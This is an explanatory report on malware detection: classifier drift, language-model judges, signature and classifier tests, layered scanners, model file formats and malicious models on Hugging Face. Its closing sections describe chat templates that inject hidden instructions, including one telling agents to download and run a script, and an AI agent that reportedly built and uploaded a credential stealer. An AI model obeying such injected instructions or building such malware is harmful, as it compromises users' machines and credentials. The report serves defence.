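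Average F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.78 for the boosted trees and from 0.99 to 0.52 for MalConv. For comparison, a scanner that flagged everything would score 0.67 if half the files in a period were malicious. Much smaller networks declined less than MalConv, including one with fewer than 18,000 adjustable numbers, which scored 0.70. Ponte and colleagues think MalConv was probably fitted too closely to the programs of its time. They also suggest that headers and import lists change less over time than code does, which would help the trees.

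Some of this loss may have causes other than time. The newer programs came from a different collection, and their dates came from a field inside the file that anyone can forge. The best classifiers' scores also rose and fell from period to period, when age alone should have made them fall steadily. F1 also depends on the share of malware in each period.

The loss can be small over shorter spans. Basciano and colleagues trained on malware seen up to October 2019 and tested on malware from January to September 2020, and their best system's performance showed no clear trend over the nine months. However, that system relies on a language model released years later, whose training data may have included text about that malware. When they switched to malware from another source, first seen in early 2017, recall fell to 54.75% at the same threshold, though the AUC was still 0.945. Most of the malware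 still scored above most harmless files, so setting a new threshold on files from the new source could recover some of the lost recall, but it would also cause more false alarms.

How often to retrain a classifier depends partly on how much work retraining takes. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares a classifier that never changes with one retrained at regular intervals and one retrained only when a statistical test detects drift. The test is meant to save work without losing accuracy. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) trains decision trees on one time window, tests them on the next, and checks whether changes in the trees' rules predict a drop in accuracy.

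A classifier can also be set to give no verdict on the files where its confidence is lowest. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) traces this approach through earlier work on drift. Basciano and colleagues' best system set aside about 6% of the test files, which someone would still have to handle, and misclassified 1.56% of the rest.

Attackers can also alter files deliberately to mislead classifiers of every kind, language models included.

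### Scores without reasons

When a YARA rule matches, an analyst can read the rule and see which bytes triggered it. A boosted-tree score is the sum of 500 leaves, and no single leaf explains it. Software can estimate which features affected the score most, and an analyst can trace MalConv's strongest responses to regions of the file. But an analyst can't learn from "high entropy in the third section" what the program does or how to prevent the same false alarm from recurring.

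Classifiers trained to describe malware have done much worse than those that only detect it. Joyce and colleagues trained one to name a file's malware family, and it was right 68% of the time. They also trained classifiers to label 92 types of behaviour, such as ransomware. The average precision was about 10%, so for a typical behaviour most of the labels were wrong. Many families and behaviours had few training examples.

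### Language models as judges

Language models can read and describe code, so they might be able to both classify a program and explain the classification. In the simplest design, a decompiler turns a compiled program back into approximate source code, and a language model classifies it as malware or harmless. Chawla and Prasad (2026) tested this design in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, using models that are now well out of date. On files from 2017, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 74% of the malware and flagged 14% of the harmless programs, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 79% of the harmless programs. Boosted trees trained on files from the same collection classified 98.5% of files correctly.

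Chawla and Prasad then trained Gemini further on 200 labelled files and tested it on 148 programs from 2025. By their own counts, the boosted trees classified 130 of the programs correctly (88%) and the tuned Gemini classified 123 (83%). Yet they report an accuracy of 74.3% for the trees and 83.2% for Gemini, and conclude that Gemini did better. Only 28 of the programs were harmless, which is too few to measure either false-positive rate precisely.

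A decompiler loses information, and different decompilers lose different parts. In *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, Efe and Raina (2026) gave five small, cheap language models the output of two decompilers at once, which improved the results for four of them. F1 ranged from 78% to 92.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest, and most errors were missed malware. Efe and Raina compiled all 100 test programs themselves, and over half of the malicious ones came from two families.

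*MARS* gave models a summary of each program (headers, imports, text strings and similar evidence) without decompiled code. It tested six models on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs:

| Model | Windows recall | Windows false positives | Linux recall | Linux false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.7% | 0.3% | 89.6% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.7% | 1.0% | 92.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.0% | 2.4% | 73.2% | 0% |
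| Gemma4-31B | 76.7% | 1.7% | 85.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.3% | 10.4% | 59.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3% | 18.5% | 95.0% | 3.3% |

The best of these results are good for models with no training on the task. But with only about 300 harmless files per platform, a model that raised no false alarms could still have a real false alarm rate of 1%, which is far too high when malware is rare. The models averaged a balanced accuracy of 92.4% on Windows programs, slightly below the classifier that used only the five surface facts. Ten malicious Linux programs got no verdict from any model, apparently because the summaries were too long, and the table counts them as misses.

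Basciano and colleagues removed the shortcuts they knew of and got a much worse result from a direct question. They used decision models, a type introduced in September 2026 that reads a text and a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer. They gave one of these, CLM-8B, a description of each Windows program together with decompiled code, and tried several ways of getting a verdict:

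| Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One question: is this malware? | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| 32 questions about behaviour, combined by boosted trees | 57.9% | 1.2% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal representation of the text | 90.9% | 1.1% |
| The 32 answers and the internal representation together | 93.5% | 1.5% |
| Simple classifier on the tools' findings, without a language model | 88.2% | 1.9% |

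CLM-8B is far smaller than the best models in the *MARS* test, which may explain part of the difference. In this experiment, most of the accuracy came from training on labelled files, and the language model added only a few points to the accuracy of a simple classifier using the same tools. Rewording the questions changed 19% of the best system's verdicts. About one harmless file in seven got no verdict because one of the analysis tools had produced no record for it.

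The 32 answers also only partly explain the verdicts. An analyst can read that the program writes code into another process, but the answers alone caught only 57.9% of the malware. The rest of the recall depends on an internal representation that nobody can read. In *MARS*, the model only lists claims about the program, and a fixed formula turns them into a verdict. Analysts can inspect the formula, but accuracy was 4 to 21 percentage points lower than when the same models gave the verdict directly. A model that gives a verdict directly can also give a plausible reason, but that reason may not be what produced the verdict.

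An agent, a language model that chooses and runs its own tools, can investigate further. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (August 2025) describes an agent that decompiles a program, examines its functions one by one and records the evidence for each claim. It can call a separate tool to check its claims against that record. On Windows drivers, it had a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 2%. On a harder test of nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems had failed to classify, it caught 26% of the malware, with a false-positive rate of 4% and a precision of 89%.

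Applying the formula above to those three figures shows that a little over half of the hard files were malicious. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, the same agent's precision would be under 1%. The agent could help with files that are already suspect, but it would be a poor first filter for everything a company downloads.

Finding a few malicious functions inside a large, otherwise legitimate program is harder still. In *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a test published by the software company Quesma in early 2026, AI agents search compiled programs of about 40 megabytes for hidden ways in. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at publication, with a success rate of 49%, but Quesma says it often flagged safe programs as dangerous. The model is second in a later version of the ranking.

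## Choosing between signatures and classifiers, or using both

To choose between signatures and a learned classifier, a buyer needs to see both tested on the same files. Such tests are hard to run on commercial products, because most now combine the two methods and their makers reveal little about how. *Beyond the Hype* (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2020) reports one led from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers obtained licences for four commercial products on condition that they didn't name them. Two ran on the user's own computer, one using only signatures and the other, according to its vendor, only machine learning.

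The test is dated, since the computers ran Windows 7 and 10 and the figures below come from the 2022 version of the paper. But it evaluated the two methods separately, so it shows where each one fails.

### Equal totals, different failures

Bridges and colleagues sent 2,554 malicious and 982 harmless files to computers on a closed network and recorded which ones each product flagged. Most of the malware came from a public collection, but the team also made 403 new malicious Windows programs and kept them off any machine with internet access, so no vendor could have seen them. Another 199 files were valid in two formats at once, such as a malicious Java archive that is also an image.

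| Malicious files | Number | Recall, signature tool | Recall, machine-learning tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office documents | 400 | 78.2% | 0% |
| PDFs | 400 | 51.2% | 0% |
| Java archives (JAR) | 325 | 8.9% | 0% |
| 32-bit Windows programs | 400 | 50.5% | 85.5% |
| 64-bit Windows programs | 400 | 23.3% | 77.7% |
| Newly made Windows programs | 403 | 3.5% | 48.6% |
| Programs imitating skilled attackers | 27 | 66.7% | 63.0% |
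| Files valid in two formats | 199 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 2,554 | 34.2% | 33.9% |

The signature tool detected about 874 files and the machine-learning tool detected 866, but they were mostly different files. All of the machine-learning tool's detections were Windows programs, and it caught 70% of those, compared with 27% for the signature tool. Most of the signature tool's detections were documents and Java archives, where the machine-learning tool found nothing. A different mix of documents and programs could have put either tool well ahead, so a single recall figure for a mixed collection depends as much on the mix as on the scanner.

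The classifier's zeros may reflect files it skipped, because its vendor promised verdicts only for certain file types. It probably didn't examine all 1,125 files and misjudge every malicious one. Skipping files would be a failure of coverage rather than of recall, but the user gets no alarm in either case.

All four products missed every file that was valid in two formats. Bridges and colleagues suspect that the products first identify a file's type and then run only the checks for that type.

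The signature tool raised no false alarms and had a precision of 100%. The machine-learning tool raised 29 and had a precision of 96.8%. All 29 were among the 200 harmless 32-bit programs, so it flagged about one in seven of those. Many of them were hard cases, because the harmless set deliberately included programs that another detector had often mistaken for malware.

Those precision figures come from a test set that was 72% malicious. Elsewhere in the paper, Bridges and colleagues use an estimate that 1.16% of files on real networks are malicious. At that share, the machine-learning tool's precision would be about 12%. The signature tool's precision could be as low as 57%, because flagging none of the 982 harmless files is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of 0.3%.

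### What a second tool adds

Running both tools and flagging any file that sets off either one would raise recall to 57%, with a precision of 98%. Only about 290 malicious files set off both tools.

Nearly all of this gain came from the additional file types, mainly documents, that the signature tool scanned. Among Windows programs, it added only about 40 detections to the machine-learning tool's 866. The jump from 34% to 57% is therefore weaker support for combining the methods than it appears, since a classifier that also handled documents might have made much of the same gain.

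The other two products watched network traffic and rebuilt the files that passed through it. One combined machine learning with signatures, and the other ran each file in an isolated environment. Adding either to one of the tools on the user's computer gave a recall of 60% or 61%. All four together reached 67%, so a third and fourth tool added much less than the second. (The paper's abstract gives the share of malware that went undetected as 37%, but its results table implies 33%.) It therefore makes sense to pick a second tool that detects the file types the first one misses, and to check that it does with a few test files before buying.

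### Putting a price on errors

Bridges and colleagues compared missed malware with false alarms by converting both to dollars. They assumed that checking an alarm takes an analyst an hour ($70), that cleaning up after real malware takes another four hours ($280), and that undetected malware does $2,000 of damage.

The damage builds up over time. If M is the maximum damage and α the time at which half of it has occurred, the damage after time t is:

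damage = M × 2^(−(α/t)²)

With α set at 15 minutes, an alarm within two or three minutes prevents nearly all of the damage, while an alarm after 15 minutes prevents only half. The product that ran files in isolation took 17 minutes on average, which counted against it.

For the two tools on the user's computer, which were fast enough to ignore this delay, the model reduces to:

yearly cost = licences and upkeep + harmless files × f × $70 + malicious files × (r × $350 + (1 − r) × $2,000)

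As before, r is the recall and f the false-positive rate. A network of 1,000 computers was assumed to handle 125,000 files a year, about 1,450 of them malicious. The first-year results were:

| Scanner | Cost in the first year |
| --- | --- |
| None | $2.94 million |
| Machine-learning tool | $2.39 million |
| Signature tool | $2.10 million |
| Perfect detector | $0.55 million |

The signature tool cost $294,000 less than the classifier, mostly because of the classifier's 29 false alarms. Checking false alarms accounts for about $256,000 of the difference, but that figure assumes that harmless files across the network would trigger them at the same rate as a deliberately difficult set of harmless programs. The gap would probably be smaller with more ordinary programs.

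The ranking also depends on how much damage the hard files do. These are the newly made programs, the files valid in two formats and the imitations of skilled attackers. Bridges and colleagues tried a higher damage figure for them and concluded that classifiers save a substantial amount if more than a couple of percent of malware is of this kind and missing it costs much more than missing other malware. By the paper's figures, the two tools on the user's computer break even when hard files make up about 6% of malware and each one missed costs $20,000.

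The paper doesn't calculate the cost of using those two tools together. Putting their combined recall and false alarms into the formula gives a cost of about $1.86 million, less than for either tool alone, even though the buyer pays for both licences and every false alarm.

These dollar amounts are rough guesses that a security manager found reasonable. The model is more useful as a template, because a company can enter its own labour costs, damage estimates and share of new malware. The recall figures call for more caution because four anonymous products can't represent the market. About a quarter of the malware was of the hard kinds, which is probably a far larger share than most users encounter. The closed test network also had no internet access, so the test excluded products that relied on their vendor's servers.

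### Newer tests and near-perfect scores

Independent laboratories regularly test current products, with far better results. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) covered 20 consumer products in March 2026, using 10,000 recent and widespread malware samples. The testers scanned the files offline and then online. They then ran any files the scans had missed to see whether the product would stop them or undo their changes.

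| Stage | Average | Worst product | Best product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detected by scanning offline | 91.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% |
| Detected by scanning online | 96.8% | 88.2% | 99.1% |
| Stopped by the end, including after running | 99.79% | 99.09% | 99.98% |

With an internet connection, a product can use its vendor's newest signatures and records of known good and bad files. When the file is then run, the product can also check how it behaves. On average, about 320 of the 10,000 samples passed the online scan, and only 21 did lasting harm. False alarms ranged from 2 to 54 per product.

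The two tests used such different samples that the rise from 34% to 97% can't be read as six years of progress. The newer test shows how much protection now comes from layers that the Oak Ridge test left out. Its results don't separate signatures from classifiers, so they can't update the comparison between them.

Someone deciding whether to open or forward a file should look at the online scanning figure, 96.8%. The 99.79% figure applies only if the file runs on a computer with the product installed, and a colleague who receives the forwarded file may not have it.

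In an April 2022 test, 17 of 20 products got full marks for protection and the other three scored 5.5 out of 6. Bridges and colleagues distrust such uniformly high scores, arguing that the test is too easy to tell products apart and gives buyers a false sense of safety.

AV-Comparatives answers a similar criticism from amateur testers in an undated article, *Spotlight on security*. It argues that professional tests use malware people are likely to encounter, whereas malware written for a test may never appear anywhere else. It adds that a test of scanning alone ignores a product's other defences, and that practically any product can be beaten with enough time and resources.

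That is a fair defence of the tests as a measure of everyday risk. But Bridges and colleagues made new programs to find out whether a scanner recognises something nobody has catalogued, and a test on widespread malware can't settle that. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) acknowledges that a score of 100% means only that a product blocked the 212 widespread samples in that test.

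The complaint that the tests can't separate products is weaker. In the March 2026 test, the best products each let through 2 samples and the worst let through 91. Their protection rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the worst product failed about 45 times as often as the best. Differences among the leaders, which had 2, 3 or 5 failures each, are too small to matter.

Laboratories also run harder tests that use targeted attacks. AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025) used only 15. The testing company SE Labs published a test in November 2026 that mixed targeted attacks with threats then live on the internet, according to *SE Labs Q3 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), a record kept by AMTSO, an industry body that sets testing standards. Its targeted attacks used well-established techniques, so the test doesn't show how products cope with new ones.

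VirusTotal results can't replace a test of the installed product. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) warns that engines there may run with different settings, for example without the vendor's cloud-based analysis. Bridges and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 36 desktop products with their VirusTotal versions, which had higher recall on average but more false alarms.

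### How a layered scanner works

Vendors describe their products as layered, with cheap checks first and expensive ones later, but they keep the details secret. Ponte and colleagues built an open imitation called SLIFER, the source of the earlier figures on public YARA rules. A Windows program passes through four layers:

1. YARA rules look for known patterns.
2. MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes, scores the file.
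3. Boosted trees score the file's features.
4. An emulator, which imitates Windows in software, runs the file, and another neural network judges the record of what it did.

SLIFER stops scanning a file as soon as one layer raises an alarm. If a layer fails to analyse the file, SLIFER moves to the next one, and if no layer raises an alarm, it treats the file as harmless.

The table gives the results for each layer alone and for the whole pipeline, on 17,500 malicious and 10,000 harmless files. The times are averages from a smaller sample.

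| Layer | Time, malicious file | Time, harmless file | Recall | False-positive rate | Files it failed to analyse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YARA rules | 0.03 s | 0.07 s | 34% | 0.9% | 0% |
| MalConv | 0.009 s | 0.007 s | 74% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 0.15 s | 0.22 s | 75% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| Emulation | 2.4 s | 3.0 s | 41% | 0.8% | 45% |
| Whole pipeline | 0.20 s | 6.3 s | 89% | 6.4% | 20% |

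SLIFER handles malware quickly because an early layer usually stops it. Harmless files have to go through every layer, and since nearly all files are harmless, the average user would wait about six seconds per file. (That is longer than the layers' separate times add up to, probably because emulation times vary so much.)

Adding layers also adds false alarms. The false-positive rates of the three layers before emulation add up to 6.0%, and together these layers flagged 5.8% of harmless files. Emulation raised recall only from 88% to 89%, and it raised the false-positive rate to 6.4%. It helped more with keyloggers, programs that record keystrokes, raising recall from 43% to 52%.

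Ponte and colleagues conclude that SLIFER outperforms the single models, but this depends on the thresholds. When they adjusted the thresholds to make the false-positive rates similar, the boosted trees alone, with a lower threshold, did about as well as the whole pipeline. The trees caught 95% of this malware with 7.1% false positives, and the pipeline caught 92% with 6.1%.

How failed files are counted matters more than any of this. Counting them as malicious would raise the pipeline's recall to 96%, but also its false-positive rate to 26%. Ponte and colleagues recommend counting them as harmless, which makes sense for a product that must not interrupt people's work, but not for someone deciding about one suspicious file.

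### Sending only the doubtful files onward

Signatures can also limit how far a pipeline can reduce false alarms. In *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems for Windows Malware Detection*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) ran the same 2,700 rules before a classifier. Changing the classifier's threshold could not remove the rules' false alarms. But a classifier trained only on files the rules hadn't recognised did about as well at a 1% false-positive rate as one trained on everything, so signatures can reduce the amount of training data needed.

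OBELISK, a newer design presented in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026), deals with both the fixed false alarms and the slow handling of harmless files. It keeps only the rules that flagged no harmless file in the training data. The remaining 236 rules correctly settled about 13% of the test files, with almost no false alarms.

Boosted trees then score the remaining files, using two thresholds. The fastest version treats files scoring about 0.037 or less as harmless and files scoring about 0.963 or more as malicious. Only files in between go to the emulator, which takes about 8.1 seconds per file. The trees settled about 80% of the test files, and this version caught about 96% of the malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. A version with a single threshold, which sends every file the trees don't flag to the emulator, averaged at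 least four seconds per file, roughly ten times as long as most of the other versions.

The faster version is less resistant to malware that attackers have altered to avoid detection. If the trees give a file a low enough score, it never reaches the emulator, so the attacker has one fewer layer to defeat. The slow version was the most resistant overall. Its signatures stopped about 75% of altered files when the attackers didn't know the rules, but only about 25% when they did. Attackers can read public YARA rules, so it is safer for anyone relying on those rules to assume that attackers know them.

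The best choice therefore depends on the files, the cost of each kind of error and the time available:

| Condition | Better choice | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most threats are widespread and already catalogued | Signatures | They are fast, and narrow ones raise few false alarms |
| The files are new Windows programs | Classifier | It caught 48.6% at Oak Ridge, against 3.5% for signatures |
| The classifier doesn't support the file's format | Signatures | They may still cover the format, though often poorly |
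| Malware is rare and people must check every alarm | Narrow signatures, or a classifier with a strict threshold | False alarms soon outnumber real ones |
| A missed new threat would be very expensive | Both | Extra detections can outweigh a second licence and more false alarms |
| There are many files and little time for each | Signatures, then a classifier with two thresholds | Only doubtful files need emulation |
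| Attackers can read the signatures | Classifier, with emulation of every file it doesn't flag | Attackers can alter files to avoid known rules |
| The file is valid in two formats, or the scanner can't finish | Neither | The absence of an alarm says almost nothing about the file |

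## Which model files can run code, and what has been found on hubs

A hub offers a model as a repository, a folder that usually holds several files. Some contain the weights. Others may describe the model's architecture, give settings for turning text into numbers, or define new Python classes. Loading the model can use any of these files, so a scanner that checks only the weights checks only part of what the user is about to open.

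### What each format can do

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) sorts formats by how complete they are and how they represent a model. A self-contained file is enough to restore the whole model, while a weights-only file also needs code for the architecture. Pickle and related formats are code-based, while data-based formats describe a model in a fixed notation such as JSON.

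It is hard to make a model file that is both complete and free of code. If a neural network has an unusual layer, the code for that layer has to come from the file itself, the library that loads it, or a Python file next to the weights. Boosted trees are easier to store without code because they all have the same structure. XGBoost, a popular library for them, can save a working model as plain JSON. Users who want to resume training sometimes use pickle instead because it also saves the training settings.

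| Format | What is data | What can act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pickle, PyTorch's default | Weights and the structure of the object | Any function the file names, on loading |
| Keras archive (.keras) | Weights and a JSON description of the layers | Python code in Lambda layers, on loading, unless the loader blocks it |
| HDF5 (.h5) | Weights, and in older Keras files the layers too | Lambda layers, if the file holds a whole model |
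| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of computations | Operations in the graph, some of which can reach files or the network |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of computations | Operations from a limited, predefined set |
| Safetensors | Weights | Nothing |
| GGUF | Weights and settings | A chat template, whenever the model prepares a reply |
| Python files | Nothing that a scanner can take for granted | Everything in them, if the user permits remote code |

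Keras is a library for building neural networks. Its Lambda layers let a developer put any Python expression into a model, and saving the model writes the compiled expression into the file. The loader for the newer .keras format refuses such layers by default, using a setting called "safe mode". The setting does not apply to files in the older HDF5 format.

Digregorio and colleagues looked for ways around the protections in frameworks that promise to load complete models safely. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, some in Keras's safe mode, that each let a model file run arbitrary code. JSON can't run by itself, but the loader builds the objects that the JSON describes, and a mistake in the loader can let a file's author choose harmful ones. The team's survey found that names such as "safe mode" made users more confident in the protection than these results justify.

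Researchers disagree about how safe SavedModel, the native format of Google's TensorFlow library, is. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs To Create Malicious AI* (2026) describes it as inherently more secure than pickle because it doesn't directly run arbitrary Python code. Digregorio and colleagues say that it permits arbitrary code execution by design. Both descriptions make sense if the danger comes from TensorFlow's own operations. A SavedModel file can't include new Python functions, but it can use TensorFlow's existing operations, and earlier research showed that some of these can access files and the network while the model runs. A SavedModel that loads harmlessly may therefore still do harm when it makes its first prediction.

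ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, allows only a limited set of operations. Kellas and colleagues note that attackers could abuse some operations in both ONNX and SavedModel in specific settings, but in 2025 they knew of no real attack that had used them.

Safetensors has the strongest case for being safe of any format in the table. It holds only weights, so loading it takes very few kinds of operation, and it has been through independent security audits. Researchers showed in 2021 that malware can be hidden in the least significant digits of a model's weights, and safetensors can't prevent that. But the hidden malware is loaded only as numbers, and it can't run unless another program extracts and runs it.

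### GGUF and its chat templates

GGUF is the usual format for running language models on one's own computer, with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) rated it secure against code injection, as far as was then known. That rating still seems fair for code that runs when the file is loaded, but a GGUF file also carries a program that runs later.

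That program is the chat template. Before each reply, the software running the model passes the conversation through the template, which marks who wrote each message and produces the exact text the model will read. Templates are written in Jinja, a small language with conditions and loops, so a template could add "mention a teapot in your answer" whenever the user's message contains the word "Tuesday". The chat window would show only the user's own message, without the added instruction.

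Programs like llama.cpp run templates in a restricted engine, so a template can't normally open a file or start another program by itself. But an attacker can use a template to influence the model, and through it influence a person who trusts its answers or an agent that can run commands.

Choosing another format doesn't remove the template, because models in safetensors and PyTorch formats have the same kind of template in a separate file (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*).

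A GGUF file can also carry hidden data after its weights. The header lists where each block of weights begins and ends, and loaders read only those ranges, so anything after the last block has no effect on the model and triggers no warning. The safetensors loader, by contrast, rejects a file unless the listed weights fill it exactly.

### Python files next to the weights

Safetensors files leave out the model's architecture, so for well-known designs the code for it comes from an installed library, often Hugging Face's Transformers. A new design may need classes that no library has yet, so its makers put them in Python files in the repository. The repository of the language model DeepSeek-R1, for example, includes a Python file that defines the model's configuration.

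Transformers is meant to run these files only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other Python program the user starts. Loading a model can therefore run a stranger's code even if the weights are in safetensors. PyTorch Hub, another way of sharing models, normally fetches a script from the model's GitHub repository and runs it to build the model.

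*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs, a small share of what the hubs hold. It also reviews more than 600 developer discussions, which showed persistent confusion about what allowing remote code means.

A user who turns the option on may be trusting more people than they realise. Siddiq and colleagues describe three attacks. In the first, an attacker copies a good model, adds harmful code and uploads the result as an improved version. In the second, the attacker takes over a trusted account and changes the original model. In the third, the attacker alters the files on their way to the user, or in the folder where the user's computer keeps downloaded models. Only the first is likely to fail if the user checks who published the model.

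Leaving the option off has not always stopped a model's code from running either. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw that let a model's configuration file run code even when the user had refused remote code. The flaw affected Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on computers with the add-on package kernels installed. These versions were current for about six months, until version 5.3.0 came out in March 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), version 5.2.0 had a similar flaw in the code that loads the LightGlue family of models, where a setting supplied by the model's author also overrode the user's refusal.

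Configuration files are plain data, so a scanner that looks only for programs would probably have ignored them. Both flaws were in the library that read the files, so the practical defence was to update that library.

### How common pickle still is

Two recent counts of pickle on Hugging Face differ by a factor of nearly five. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories, while Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in 9.3%. Both teams defined "popular" as roughly 1,000 or more downloads a month, but they counted different repositories:

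| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repositories | All popular ones in March 2025 | Popular ones created from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Number | 16,661 | 10,023 |
| Share with pickle | 44.9% | 9.3% |
| How they identified pickle | By file extension | By extension, then scan results or a direct check |

The March 2025 count includes models that people had been downloading for years, as well as repositories whose owners had added a safetensors version but kept the old pickle file. The later count covers only new repositories, so the two figures are compatible. Most publishers of popular new models avoid pickle, but many older pickle files are still in use.

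The difference in method matters much less. Qin and colleagues started with 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle, and their checks ruled out 580 of them. Counting files by extension alone therefore overcounts, but by far too little to explain the gap.

Neither figure gives pickle's current share among all popular repositories. If every repository in the March 2025 count had stayed popular and unchanged, adding the 10,023 newer ones would bring the share to about 32%. The real share could be well below that if many old models have fallen out of use.

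Downloads tell a similar story. In March 2025, popular repositories containing pickle had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, and the number was still rising. About 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many of the users may never have loaded the pickle. The other 400 million or so were from repositories where pickle was the only choice. Kellas and colleagues put these at 21% of popular repositories. (They also mention 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of the March total.)

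Well-known publishers also release pickle files. The newer set includes some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular pickle file in it gets 7.2 million downloads a month. Hugging Face's scan had results for 8,859 of the files. It labelled about 66% of them "safe", 34% "caution" and 21 files "unsafe". A user who downloads a popular new pickle file will therefore often see a warning and have to decide what it means.

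### Malicious pickles

Zhao and colleagues ran one of the first large searches for malicious models. They built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The scanner checked more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets and found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,700.

MalHug also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. At the time, Hugging Face's software ran a dataset's loading script by default when a user asked for the data, so downloading a dataset could be as risky as loading a model. Some of the malicious files MalHug found gave an attacker remote control of the computer, stole passwords saved in the browser or collected information about the system.

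The count of 91 is a minimum, since it includes only what MalHug could detect. The scanner examined pickle files, closely related formats and the Lambda layers in HDF5 files. It did not look for malicious GGUF files because the team had classified that format as secure.

The security company ReversingLabs reported a much smaller case in February 2025, but it exposed a fault in Hugging Face's scanning. Two models contained code that connected to an attacker's computer and gave the attacker remote control. Hugging Face had not flagged either model as unsafe.

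ReversingLabs found that the scan probably missed the models because they were packed in an unusual archive format and the pickles inside were broken. Python runs a pickle's instructions in order, so it ran the harmful part before it reached the fault. Picklescan, the tool that Hugging Face uses to check pickles, needed a valid file. When ReversingLabs tested it with a harmless broken pickle, it stopped with an error and did not report the dangerous function.

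The two models probably posed little danger to ordinary users. The archive format kept PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like tests of a new method. The company reported them on January 20, 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

### Malware in the rest of the repository

In 2025, Kellas and colleagues wrote that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle, but several cases from 2026 did not depend on it.

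In May, a repository on Hugging Face posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a real model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake repository's description page was nearly identical to the original's, but told users to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

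The repository reached number one on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. Popularity is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. The weights played no part in the attack, so a scanner that checks only weight files would have missed it.

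On November 24, 2026, the security company JFrog reported a credential stealer on Hugging Face that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody has identified the person directing it.

The agent first uploaded malicious code disguised as a small Llama model. The code was in Python files, which would run if a user permitted remote code, and in two pickle files. It collected passwords and access keys from the computer running it and sent them to another Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, which published its own API key and database password.

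Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model that had no weights at all, only code. It drew no warning from Hugging Face. Without a pickle file, a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. (Only two of the 13 posed as finished models. Nine were tests, and two were for receiving stolen data.)

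Two days later, Düzgün, writing for the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. They had been downloaded 2,428 times by November 27. Although the title includes "2400+ Victims", Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and nobody knows how many computers were infected.

Düzgün's rate of five in 3.27 million is lower than MalHug's 91 in 705,000. This can't show that hubs have become safer, because Düzgün counted malicious GGUF models, while MalHug searched for other kinds of file.

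Two of the five models, from an account called Mir2k, had a Windows trojan after the weights, in the part of the file that loaders ignore. Loading the model did not start the trojan. The account first uploaded the models with normal chat templates, then replaced them on November 26 with templates that made the model begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Running that command would start the trojan. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports 1,946 downloads for the two models combined. People who downloaded them before November 26 have the trojan but not the template containing the command to start it.

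The other three models, from an account called timdedid, contained no trojan. When the user's message included a common phrase, their templates added a false system instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark couldn't obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

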